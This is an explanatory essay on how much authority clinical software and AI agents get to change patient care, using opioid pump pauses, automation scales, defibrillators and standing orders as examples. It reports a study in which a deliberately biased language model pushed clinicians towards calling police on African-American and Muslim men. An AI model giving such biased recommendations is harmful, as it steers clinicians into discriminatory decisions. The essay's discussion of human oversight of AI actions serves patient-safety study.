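# Human authorization of AI actions in clinical care: why early systems report first or act only when a person activates them

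## Clinical decision support and the step from advice to treatment

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations while they make decisions. For example, if a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, the software shows a warning before the order goes out. It can also show a nurse that a patient's risk score, calculated from vital signs, has risen overnight. In both cases, the clinician decides how to respond, and the patient's care does not change until they act.

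Some software goes beyond advice and can take remedial actions, which are steps that change a patient's care to correct a detected problem, such as pausing an infusion, placing an order or renewing a drug. It can prepare the action and wait for a click, or act without one. Hospitals that adopt such software have to decide who authorizes these actions and who can stop them. The cautious approach is that a new system should begin by reporting, or should act only when a person activates it. The objection is that human reviewers also miss errors, and that a patient can come to harm while the software waits for a reviewer.

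### What the software does and where its data come from

The term "clinical decision support" covers any system designed to improve decisions about diagnosis or treatment, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) lists three tasks: diagnosing patients, selecting treatments, and predicting how a disease or a treatment will turn out.

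Clinicians mostly encounter clinical decision support when they order drugs. The software suggests a default dose, route and frequency, then checks the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs. More elaborate systems also check laboratory results, and warn a doctor who orders a drug that can damage the kidneys if the patient's creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) is already high. Software can also flag omissions, such as a missing order for blood clot prevention after a joint replacement. By 2017, according to PSNet, more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic records with some form of decision support.

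Those electronic records supply most of the input. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on a simulated record system, gives a reasonable list of what software can read there: diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, social history, drug orders, completed procedures, clinicians' notes, and requests for tests or referrals. The test uses FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data that the major record vendors support. Bedside monitors and infusion pumps add streams of readings.

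Gaps in clinical data matter more once software acts on the data. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* describes a sample of pump records from a neonatal intensive care unit. The drug's identifier was present in 89% of records and a valid patient identifier in 76%, but only 68% had both. For roughly a third of the records, a program monitoring the pumps could not have reliably linked the flow rate to both a patient and a drug.

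### How an order reaches the patient

PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019) divides the path of a drug order into four steps. A clinician selects the drug, dose and frequency. Someone in the pharmacy reads the order, which caused many problems when orders were handwritten. A pharmacist checks for interactions and allergies and releases the drug. Finally, a nurse administers the drug in a hospital, or the patient or a caregiver does so at home.

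Electronic ordering made the early steps safer. In a 2013 meta-analysis that PSNet cites, prescribing errors were 48% less likely with electronic ordering than with paper. The effect on patient harm is less clear. In usability tests, systems with decision support still let unsafe orders through, and clinicians could easily bypass the safety steps.

At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug, and the record logs the dose. If the drug must go into a vein over hours, an infusion pump delivers it. A "smart" pump has a drug library, which *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* describes as a set of standard concentrations and safe dosing ranges that the hospital can customize. The pump alerts the nurse when someone programs a dose outside those ranges.

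In some hospitals the record system also programs the pump. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023) describe this at Parkview Health, a group of 11 hospitals in the American Midwest. When the nurse scans a barcode, one channel of the pump receives the settings that the prescriber ordered and the pharmacist approved. The nurse then reviews the settings on the pump's display and accepts them. This removes about 86% of the keystrokes. A manager at a US hospital, interviewed for *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes*, said that all the nurse now has to do is "click and say, yes, I accept". The manager meant this as praise, since nurses make mistakes when they type in rates by hand, but it also shows how little the last human check can involve.

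Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues report in their 2025 review, *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability*, that about 88% of US hospitals had smart pumps by 2020 but only 9–15% had linked them to the record. The reviewers work for Becton Dickinson, which makes pumps, so they have an interest in more hospitals adopting these links. The links can also fail. At Parkview, staff noticed that orders no longer filled in the rate on the pumps. Early questions about recent software upgrades did not identify the problem, but pump data later showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, and the upgrades turned out to be the cause. Nurses there still program pumps by hand during cardiac arrests, trauma care and emergency transport.

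### Where a remedial action enters the path

Software can enter the medication process at any point, and the entry point determines how many people can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. If the software drafts an order for a doctor to sign, the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse can each stop it. If the software places the order itself, it skips the doctor, but the pharmacist and the nurse normally still check it. A command sent straight to a running infusion pump skips all three, so it can affect the patient before anyone has reviewed it.

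The step from showing information to changing care should be treated as a large one, mainly because a mistaken remedial action changes the patient's care without any further mistake by a clinician. A mistaken warning wastes attention and may push a clinician into a wrong treatment, but the patient's care changes only if the clinician makes a mistake too.

The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* would reserve the most regulatory scrutiny for systems that are fully autonomous or act directly on patient data alone. It describes support that passes through a clinician as generally seen as lower risk, which is a policy judgement rather than a measurement. It also warns that having a clinician check the output is insufficient, because the clinician has limited information during any one encounter.

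Requiring human authorization also has a drawback. A remedial action responds to something that has already gone wrong, and the patient's condition can change before a person authorizes the action.

### A patient on an opioid infusion

A patient recovering from surgery may receive an opioid through a pump, often as patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), in which the patient presses a button for a dose and the pump enforces limits. Opioids can slow breathing, make it shallower or stop it for a while, often with increasing sleepiness. A clip on the finger measures oxygen in the blood, and a thin tube under the nose samples exhaled carbon dioxide, but both can come loose. If the monitor shows the patient's breathing slowing down, the patient may be in danger or a sensor may have slipped.

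A nurse at the bedside could usually sort this out quickly, but nurses on a general ward check patients at intervals. *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward* cites research in which a substantial number of severe episodes began within 15 minutes of the last nursing check. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* points out that the check can also hide the problem, because it briefly rouses the patient and raises the breathing rate.

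There is a case for continuous monitoring, but continuous readings contain many dips. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* describes a test of a pump linked to vital signs in 19 patients after surgery. Every patient's blood oxygen fell below 95% at least briefly. It stayed low for more than 60 seconds in 13 patients, for three minutes in eight, and for five minutes in six. The researchers saw no significant adverse events. A rule that paused the pump at the first reading below 95% would have paused it for all 19 patients, while a rule that waited five minutes would have paused it for six. The study is very small, but it shows how much the choice of threshold can change the number of patients whose pump is paused.

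Even the frequency of the problem depends on the definition. *Postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression monitoring in the context of supplemental oxygen* gives 0.04% to 0.5% of patients if one counts those who received naloxone, the drug that reverses opioids, and 23% to 41% if one counts slow breathing or low oxygen. The PRODIGY trial, which monitored ward patients on opioids continuously, found at least one episode in 46%. *Early Detection of Respiratory Depression Episodes* lists what counted as an episode:

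- five or fewer breaths a minute for at least three minutes
- blood oxygen at or below 85% for at least three minutes
- exhaled carbon dioxide at or below 15 mm Hg, or at or above 60, for at least three minutes
- a pause in breathing of more than 30 seconds
- any respiratory adverse event related to opioids

When the reading drops, the software could display it and do nothing more, sound an alarm, propose pausing the pump and wait for a nurse to agree, or pause the pump on its own.

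Commercial pumps can already pause automatically. LSUHSC's *Alaris® PCA module*, a training course for nurses, explains that the pump sounds an alarm and pauses the opioid when oxygen or exhaled carbon dioxide readings cross limits set by the hospital. Staff can adjust the limits at the bedside for a particular patient. According to the course, a prompt appears on the main display after a pause, and the monitor keeps alarming while the readings stay out of range. A nursing sheet from CHI Saint Joseph Health tells the nurse to assess the patient, confirm that someone has dealt with the patient's status and the readings, and restart the pump according to hospital policy.

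The two possible mistakes differ greatly in severity. If the sensor has slipped and the pump pauses, the patient is in pain until a nurse arrives. If the patient really has stopped breathing properly and the pump keeps running, it delivers more opioid, and the patient can go into respiratory arrest. This makes the opioid pause an unusually good candidate for automatic action, but the same reasoning may not hold for other drugs. Wrongly pausing a drug that maintains blood pressure, for example, could be more dangerous than failing to pause it. A pause also does nothing about the opioid already in the patient's body, so someone has to come to the bedside even if the pump pauses automatically.

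### False alarms, missed cases and positive predictive value

Any detector makes two kinds of error. It raises false alarms for patients who don't have the problem and misses cases in patients who do. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system doesn't flag. Clinicians at the bedside need a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of the system's alerts or proposals that are correct.

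Suppose a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 2% have the condition. It flags 16 of the 20 patients who have the condition (80%) and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 who don't (10%).

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 16 / 114, or 14%. About six alerts in seven are false. In general,

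$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. When the condition is rare, the healthy group is so large that even a small error rate within it swamps the true alerts.

The opioid figures show how strong this effect is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be about 4% at a prevalence of 0.5% (the top of the naloxone range) and about 87% at PRODIGY's 46%. These numbers are only illustrations, because a real detector wouldn't keep the same sensitivity and specificity across such different definitions of the condition. Still, they're a good reason to distrust any accuracy claim that omits how common the condition was among the patients tested.

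Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the system waits for a longer dip in oxygen, it gives fewer false alarms but flags some patients late or never. Reducing both errors at once requires better information, such as a reading from a second sensor that would show whether the first has slipped.

The harm from the 98 false alerts depends on what the software is allowed to do. If it sounds an alarm, nurses make 98 needless trips, and PSNet warns that too many nonspecific warnings lead clinicians to ignore critical ones. If it pauses the pump, 98 patients lose pain relief unnecessarily, while 16 get help before a nurse arrives. Neither design helps the four patients the software misses. A positive predictive value of 14% is therefore not enough to decide whether the software should act. That value might be tolerable for a short opioid pause, but it would be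 alarming for a system that stopped a blood-pressure drug.

### From fixed rules to agents that prepare orders

Developers built the first decision support systems more than 40 years ago, mostly from explicit rules, such as showing a warning if the patient's record lists an allergy to a prescribed drug. Such rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only the situations that someone anticipated.

Predictive models came next. They learn patterns from past patients and produce a risk score or a forecast. Good forecasts often changed nothing. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that almost all decision support tools of the previous 30 years had failed in moving from the laboratory to the clinic. They were working on a tool for deciding which patients should receive an implanted heart pump, and the earlier fieldwork they drew on found that doctors hardly ever made that decision at a computer.

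The latest step is the agent, a language model that works toward a goal by planning steps, calling other software and using the results to continue. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, give the example of an agent asked to optimize a patient's blood thinners. It could retrieve guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for interactions and recommend a monitoring plan. They call the distinction between recommendation and execution critical, and say that current applications do only preparatory work and leave final decisions to people.

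The technical step from advice to treatment is already small. The agents in *PhysicianBench* have one set of tools to read the record and another to write to it, including by creating drug orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. They work on a test server with isolated patient records, so *PhysicianBench* shows what such software can attempt but not what a hospital would let it do. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter for clinical and operational leaders, states that an assistant from Epic, a large vendor of record systems, can already query clinical data and fill in sets of orders in advance. Once a record system accepts orders from software, the difference between a draft and a live order may be little more than a permission setting.

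Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, place two boundaries on the route from advice to treatment. Software crosses the first when it prepares a ready-to-run order that a clinician must explicitly authorize for that patient before release. It crosses the second when it acts without that authorization. They treat greater autonomy as optional and argue that for some tasks it may be right to stop at advice or at actions a clinician has confirmed.

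## Five ways to divide the authority to act

Vendors and researchers call clinical software "assistive", "semi-autonomous" or "autonomous", and they don't use the words consistently. It is clearer to ask who has to do something before the patient's care changes, and what happens if nobody responds. Five arrangements, or modes, cover most systems:

- Report: the system shows information or raises an alert. It proposes no remedial action and can't carry one out.
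- Recommend: the system names a specific remedial action, but a clinician has to carry it out.
- Act on activation: the system prepares an action and carries it out only after a person approves that action for that patient.
- Act unless vetoed: the system announces an action and carries it out unless a person stops it within a set time.
- Act and inform afterwards: the system carries out the action at once and then notifies a person.

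### The opioid pump in each mode

Suppose a patient is on a continuous opioid infusion at two in the morning. The monitor has shown five breaths a minute for three minutes, and the nearest nurse is at the far end of the ward. The remedy is to pause the pump.

In report mode, an alarm sounds and the display shows the breathing rate. The pump keeps running until the nurse hears the alarm, works out what it means, walks to the bed and presses pause.

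Recommend mode adds a suggested action to the display, such as "pause the infusion". This saves some thinking, probably more for a new nurse than for an experienced one. It also adds a source of error, because the advice can be bad or incomplete even when the reading is right. The nurse still has to walk over and press pause, and the pump keeps running if nobody comes.

A system that acts only when a person activates it needs a connection to the pump. It sends a request to the nurse's phone, and one press pauses the infusion. That takes seconds, but the nurse can approve the pause without seeing the patient. A nurse who has to walk to the bed will often notice that a sensor has slipped. If nobody presses the button, the pump keeps running, as it would after an unanswered alarm.

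"Act unless vetoed" reverses the default, so the system acts if nobody responds. For example, it announces that the pump will pause in 30 seconds, and a nurse who can see that the sensor has come off cancels the pause. The veto is useful only if someone with better information can reach the button in time, so with no nurse nearby, this mode is equivalent to an automatic pause with a 30-second delay.

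In the last mode, the pump pauses immediately and then sounds an alarm, as the commercial pumps described earlier do. The pause is automatic, but a nurse has to restart the infusion. If nobody responds, the opioid stays off and the patient may wake up in pain. The alarm is essential because pausing the infusion doesn't counteract the opioid already given.

What happens when nobody responds changes only once in this list, between activation and veto. For a patient whom nobody is watching, a system that acts only on activation therefore has the same result as a plain alarm. Unlike an alarm, though, the software can command the pump, so a programming error or a careless press can change the treatment.

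### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely, including the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms. Later authors usually give their ten levels in roughly this form:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
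3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event for reporting.
10. It decides and acts without involving the person at all.

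Levels 5, 6 and 7 correspond to act on activation, act unless vetoed, and act and inform afterwards. The scale measures more than one thing. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in what the person must do, and levels 7 to 10 mostly in what the person finds out. A breathing alarm that proposes no action is hard to place on the scale. Level 1 seems to fit because the alarm doesn't help the person choose an action, but the software has done all of the measuring.

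*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The breathing alarm is highly automated in acquisition and analysis, but not at all in decision or action. The linked pumps at Parkview Health are nearly the opposite, since a prescriber chooses the dose and the software enters most of the settings. A hospital learns very little from hearing that either system is "highly automated" unless it also knows which function is meant.

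Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A nurse who used to count breaths at the bedside now responds to breathing-rate alarms and can make different mistakes.

### The A0 to A4 gradient

On Liu and Liu's scale for clinical software, the software gives information at A0 and advice at A1. At A2, which they call human-confirmed execution, it carries out an action once a person has confirmed it. At A3 it acts on its own within set bounds, and at A4 it manages care by itself and adapts its approach. The two boundaries described earlier are on either side of A2. Preparing ready-to-run orders separates A2 from A1, and the "delegation boundary" separates it from A3.

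The level depends on whether the system has authority to execute and whether a person authorizes each case. Liu and Liu describe other features separately, including how strongly the system influences the decision, how far its actions reach in time, and whether its scope can adapt. They also pair each level with a record of permissions and a safety case.

By these definitions, "act unless vetoed" belongs in A3, because A2 requires explicit and informed authorization and a nurse's silence is neither. The gradient puts a pump with a 30-second countdown at the same level as a pump that pauses immediately, which seems to lose an important detail, at least on wards where someone can respond within the 30 seconds. But A4 captures a difference that the five modes miss. A pump that pauses at a fixed limit and a system that manages and adapts a patient's pain relief for days could both act first and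 inform afterwards, but the second has much more authority.

The gradient applies to a task and an action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) also classifies tasks instead of devices, and *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends that institutions assign authority task by task. For example, tools for managing clinicians' inboxes route messages, draft replies and, in some configurations, send the replies to patients, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*. Two hospitals could run the same tool in different modes.

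### Three arrangements in fluid therapy

The technical difference between modes can be small, as it is in systems that give intravenous fluid. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) reviews ten systems that repeatedly measure a patient's state and adjust the fluid. A full closed loop has a sensor (such as a blood pressure monitor), a controller that compares the reading with a target and calculates a new rate, and an actuator (such as an infusion pump) that delivers fluid at that rate.

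A decision support system in this field has a controller but lacks a direct link to the sensor, the actuator or both, so the clinician types in the readings, adjusts the pump by hand, or does both. A provider-in-the-loop system can have every component of a full closed loop, but its designers have made it wait for the clinician's approval. Avital and colleagues note that the controller's algorithm can be nearly the same in these two systems and in a full closed loop. Developers can turn either system into a full closed loop by connecting the missing hardware or removing the approval step.

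The review also uses a separate four-level scale, based mainly on who sets the goal. At level 1, control is completely manual. At level 2, the clinician sets the target, and at level 3 the system does. At level 4, the system also chooses the type of therapy and decides when to start and stop it. None of the ten systems reached level 3. So a "fully" closed loop in this field can change the fluid rate without approval, but a clinician still sets the target, such as a blood pressure.

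The table shows roughly how the scales line up, using the opioid pump for the default.

| Mode | If nobody responds | Sheridan and Verplank | Liu and Liu | Fluid therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Pump keeps running | No clear level | A0 | No equivalent |
| Recommend | Pump keeps running | 2 to 4 | A1 | Decision support |
| Act on activation | Pump keeps running | 5 | A2 | Provider in the loop |
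| Act unless vetoed | Pump pauses | 6 | A3 | No separate category |
| Act and inform afterwards | Pump pauses | 7 | A3 or A4 | Full closed loop |

One of the fluid arrangements fits the review's terms badly. If a clinician types in the blood pressure and the software then drives the pump, the system counts as a decision support system, even though the software carries out the action.

### In, on and out of the loop

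Many policies use only three terms. A human is "in the loop" if the process needs a person's input to continue, "on the loop" if the process runs by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if it runs without direct human intervention. In these terms, act on activation puts the nurse in the loop, and act unless vetoed puts the nurse on the loop. Act and inform afterwards is harder to place, because the nurse is out of the loop when the pump pauses but can intervene a minute later by restarting it.

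Authors disagree about whether an approval button puts the clinician in the loop or on the loop. Avital and colleagues treat a system that needs the clinician's approval as the standard case of a human in the loop. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, would often classify the same system as having a human on the loop. They use computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, to classify arrangements by how much a person's answer can affect the result. A question to the person is a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and stopping the machine doesn't count as an output.

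Chiodo and colleagues use the example of a route planner in a car to explain their terms. In "trivial monitoring", a form of human on the loop, the planner shows one route and the driver can only accept or reject it, so there is no real query. In "endpoint action", the driver chooses from several routes at the end. In "involved interaction", the driver and the planner work out the route together through repeated questions. For the opioid pump, a prompt that offers only a pause would be trivial monitoring, and one that lets the nurse choose between pausing the infusion and halving the rate would be endpoint action. The word "trivial" refers to the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that being able to stop a machine is a crucial safety role.

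Their distinction is useful because a nurse who can only accept or reject contributes less judgement than one who can choose a different treatment. But it doesn't capture what happens when nobody responds. A system can wait for approval, or it can start a countdown and act unless someone objects. In both cases the person can only allow or stop the action, so both seem to count as trivial monitoring. Yet if the nurse is busy elsewhere, the opioid keeps running under the first design and is turned off under the second.

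"Delegated" also has two meanings. Shujaat uses "delegated execution" for level 3 of his six levels, where a system carries out a predefined task after a clinician initiates it. One of his examples is software that sends a design off for manufacture once the clinician has approved the surgical plan. Liu and Liu would probably call this human-confirmed execution, which comes before their delegation boundary. For Shujaat, delegation begins when the software first does anything to the clinical environment, while for Liu and Liu it begins when a person stops authorizing each case. Both definitions are defensible, but a hospital policy that banned "delegated execution" would rule out different systems depending on which one it used.

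The meaning of "autonomy" varies too. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it to include recommending actions as well as taking them, so under that definition a system can have some autonomy without being able to change anything. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also want clinical teams to state who initiated a task, who approved any escalation, who performed a rescue and who remained accountable. A hospital would learn more from those details than from any of the loop phrases.

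It isn't clear that clinicians would apply any of these scales consistently. Shujaat states that nobody has yet validated his framework empirically, and Liu and Liu say that independent evaluators still have to test whether people agree on the classifications.

### Three defibrillators

A defibrillator delivers an electric shock to stop a life-threatening heart rhythm. The three common types described here all use software to detect the rhythm and all treat it with a shock, but each works in a different mode.

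The semi-automatic defibrillators found in airports and offices act on activation. A rescuer sticks pads on the patient's chest, the software analyses the rhythm, and a voice prompt tells the rescuer to press a button. If nobody presses it, there is no shock. Most rescuers can't read a heart rhythm well enough to check the diagnosis, but they can see whether someone is touching the patient, which the software can't. Waiting for them adds little delay, since somebody has to be there to apply the pads anyway. The device also blocks the rescuer from giving a shock when the software finds no need for one, much as a hard stop blocks a drug order.

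A wearable defibrillator acts unless vetoed. When the vest detects a dangerous heart rhythm, it sounds an alarm and gives the patient time to hold off the shock by pressing buttons. If the patient doesn't respond, it delivers the shock. This works well because the rhythms that most urgently need a shock usually make people lose consciousness, so a lack of response is evidence that the patient needs one. A patient who is awake enough to press the buttons probably doesn't need the shock yet. If a bystander presses them instead, the patient may go without a shock they need.

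A nurse's silence on a ward doesn't show whether a patient is breathing properly, because the nurse may be helping someone else. The success of a veto in a wearable defibrillator, where silence does carry information about the patient, is therefore weak evidence for giving nurses a veto over an infusion pump. A nurse's veto needs a different justification, such as that a mistaken pause does much less harm than a missed one.

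An implanted defibrillator treats the patient without waiting for approval, because the patient might be alone or asleep and a few minutes' delay can be fatal. It mostly acts and informs people afterwards, since the patient usually feels the shock and the device stores a record for the clinic. Many implants can also try a burst of rapid pacing, which the patient may not notice. If the clinic learns of the pacing only when someone reads the device's memory, the arrangement is closer to Sheridan and Verplank's level 8, where a person finds out only by asking.

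The choice of mode for these devices depends mostly on who is present and what that person knows, so it would be a mistake to rank them from primitive to advanced. Avital and colleagues likewise note that a higher level of automation in fluid controllers doesn't necessarily mean a more sophisticated system.

### Worklists, ticked boxes and standing orders

Some software changes care without controlling a drug or a device. Suppose a hospital's software scores brain scans for the likelihood of bleeding and moves the high-scoring scans to the top of the radiologist's list without telling anyone. This software acts, because it decides who goes first without anyone's approval, and that order is part of patients' care. Its developer might call this reporting, since the radiologist still reads every scan and the software treats nobody. But the software doesn't even meet the definition of "act and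 inform afterwards", because it doesn't tell anyone that it changed the order.

The classification matters because a missed case can do more harm on a reordered list than under a pure alert. If an alert misses a bleed, the patient is left about where they would have been without the software, unless the radiologist has come to rely on it. On a list of 20 scans that take six minutes each, the third patient would wait 12 minutes. If software that reorders the list misses that patient's bleed and gives the scan the lowest score, the scan drops to the bottom and the wait becomes 114 minutes. Marking the scans that have moved would at least let the radiologist notice and undo the change.

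An order set is a list of orders that doctors often place together, for example after a hip replacement. In a pre-ticked set, some of the orders are already selected when the doctor opens it. Nothing happens unless the doctor signs, so the set as a whole needs activation. But when the doctor signs, every ticked order goes ahead unless the doctor has unticked it. Each ticked order therefore works much like an action with a veto, except that there is no countdown.

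The A2 level requires authorization that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. A signature on a pre-ticked set for one patient is explicit and specific, but whether it is informed depends on whether the doctor read the list. The doctor may know by heart the ticks a committee chose years ago, but if an AI agent chose them this morning from the patient's record, the doctor has to look at each box.

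A standing order authorizes a whole class of cases in advance. For instance, a doctor signs a rule that nurses may give naloxone to any patient on opioids whose breathing falls below a certain rate. No doctor approves the individual dose, but a nurse still judges whether the rule fits the case. If the sensor has fallen off and the patient is awake and talking, the nurse won't give the drug.

If software carries out the same kind of order, nobody makes that judgement. The software checks the criteria it has data for and acts. A hospital could truthfully say that a doctor had authorized the action, but nobody would have approved it for this patient. The arrangement is therefore "act unless vetoed" if there is a countdown and "act and inform afterwards" if there isn't, rather than "action on activation". The limits that a hospital sets for its opioid pumps work in the same way.

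Advance authorization can also apply to a single patient, as when a cardiologist programs an implanted defibrillator or a clinician sets the target for a closed-loop fluid system. These decisions are more specific than a standing order, but they still fall beyond Liu and Liu's delegation boundary because nobody authorizes the particular action when it happens. A cardiologist who spends half an hour choosing the settings may well still think harder about the patient than a nurse who approves a request on a phone at two in the morning. But the cardiologist can't know what state the patient will be in when the device acts.

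## The argument for letting early systems report first

A hospital that installs a new monitoring system has to choose a mode for its first day on the ward. The argument for starting with reporting or activation has five premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how often the system is wrong on this ward.
2. Clinicians can catch a wrong report before it harms the patient, but often can't catch a wrong action.
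3. Clinicians know things about the patient that the record doesn't hold.
4. Reporting produces the evidence that a hospital needs before it gives the system more authority.
5. A person has to be answerable for what happens to the patient.

The premises don't all support the same mode. For example, what a clinician can see at the bedside is a better reason for an alarm that brings a nurse to the bed than for a request the nurse can approve by phone.

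### An unknown error rate

A vendor can usually quote a sensitivity and a specificity from earlier patients, but a hospital's positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is there. Treatment habits also differ between wards. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) followed six intensive-care teams in four hospitals of one US health system and found that practice varied dramatically even there. One clinician called their own unit an "evidence-free zone". A model that has learned one hospital's treatment choices may give poor advice in another, and some models that did well in development have done much worse in new hospitals.

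Hospitals use a drug that has passed its trials without testing it again on each ward, but this is only a limited precedent for software, which depends on local sensors, data entry and links. Patients' records also differ more between hospitals than their bodies do. Nobody has measured the ward's existing error rate either, and nurses who check patients at intervals certainly miss some episodes. This is a reason to measure both the ward's error rate and the software's, but it doesn't justify handing over treatment before anyone has measured either.

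The premise is much weaker for simple devices. A pump that pauses when a patient's breathing slows to five breaths a minute has few ways to behave differently on a new ward, as long as the sensor works.

Liu and Liu would base a system's authority on evidence from the particular deployment, and would withhold, downgrade or suspend its actions when the supporting conditions fail. On that view, a known error rate can become unknown again. A software upgrade like the one that broke the pump links at Parkview Health would be a reason to return the system to reporting until someone had checked it.

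### Catching a mistake before it reaches the patient

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives some direct evidence from an experiment on mental health emergencies. The researchers showed 438 clinicians summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and asked them to choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some of the clinicians also saw advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased towards calling the police for African-American and Muslim men.

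When the biased model advised clinicians that they "should call for police help", their decisions became biased too. Their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When the biased model only flagged a risk of violence, neither difference was detectable. Clinicians weren't ignoring the flags, since they tended to follow those from an unbiased model. This was an online test with invented callers, and choosing between police and medical help is very different from ordering a drug. Still, the mistaken reports did less damage than the mistaken recommendations, although both left the decision to the clinician.

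A wrong action is harder to catch, partly because people get worse at stepping in as automation does more. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when they had to take over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

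But reports can also steer people. In a second study, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 25 doctors in specialist training four complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body injures its own tissues. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors who saw an AI display mentioning diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. One of the six doctors who saw no AI considered them. Mentioning diuretics seemed to be enough to make doctors consider them, whatever the display showed about them.

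So the premise is only partly true. A doctor who follows the system's suggestion still has to place the order, which gives several chances to catch a mistake but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. The premise also doesn't account for correct reports that nobody responds to in time.

### What the record leaves out

For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven intensive-care clinicians at a teaching hospital in Bristol. One doctor said you have to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient to judge whether they can safely leave intensive care. A patient with delirium, for instance, may need someone there constantly to keep them safe, which is hard to capture in data. A nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal in general but quite abnormal for certain groups of patients.

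In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of an AI that recommends sepsis treatment, eleven clinicians said that a bedside assessment, which the AI had no access to, would be a helpful next step. Participants considered information from the bedside more reliable than any of the data the AI used.

The record also contains things the clinician has forgotten. One of the Bristol doctors admitted that everyone misses things, such as a drug that someone has already given or an abnormal blood test. A nurse who approves a pause from the far end of the ward may have no bedside knowledge to add.

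Both objections are valid but limited, and they narrow the premise. Human review adds information when the reviewer has seen the patient recently or goes to look. A hospital that prefers activation could put the button at the bedside, but the wait would be longer.

### Learning from reports

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a 1990s Microsoft system that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. In manual mode, LookOut acted only when the user clicked on it, but it could show a red check mark whenever it would have acted in automatic mode. The user could therefore judge the automation before switching it on. A clinical system can produce the same kind of evidence by logging the action it would have taken.

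The amount of evidence needed depends on the question. If a system is right either 20% or 90% of the time, ten carefully checked proposals will almost always show which. With 20% accuracy, it would get six or more right only 0.6% of the time, and with 90% accuracy, it would get five or fewer right only 0.2% of the time. Telling 60% from 65% takes several hundred proposals. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. After 300 proposals without a catastrophic one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

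A more serious problem is that reporting can change the outcome the hospital is trying to measure. Suppose the alarm sounds, the nurse rouses the patient, and the patient's breathing recovers. The record then shows an alert with no respiratory arrest after it, which looks like a false alarm. Approvals aren't a reliable measure either, because clinicians can approve wrong proposals and reject right ones. If the system only reports slow breathing, the hospital gets evidence about the detector but not about what happens when the pump pauses.

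Hospitals can deal with most of this by running a silent trial, in which the system works on live patient data but the treating clinicians don't see its output, and by having independent reviewers judge a sample of its proposals. But hospitals can't learn from reporting alone how staff behave once the software acts by itself, so they have to let it act, within limits, to find out.

### A person who can answer for the decision

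*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, points out that a system that recommends an action must presuppose value judgements. For an opioid pump, one such judgement is how much pain is acceptable for a given gain in safety. A system that only describes the patient leaves more of these judgements to the clinician, but someone still has to decide what to measure and where to set the alarm. The paper adds that descriptive information isn't value-free either.

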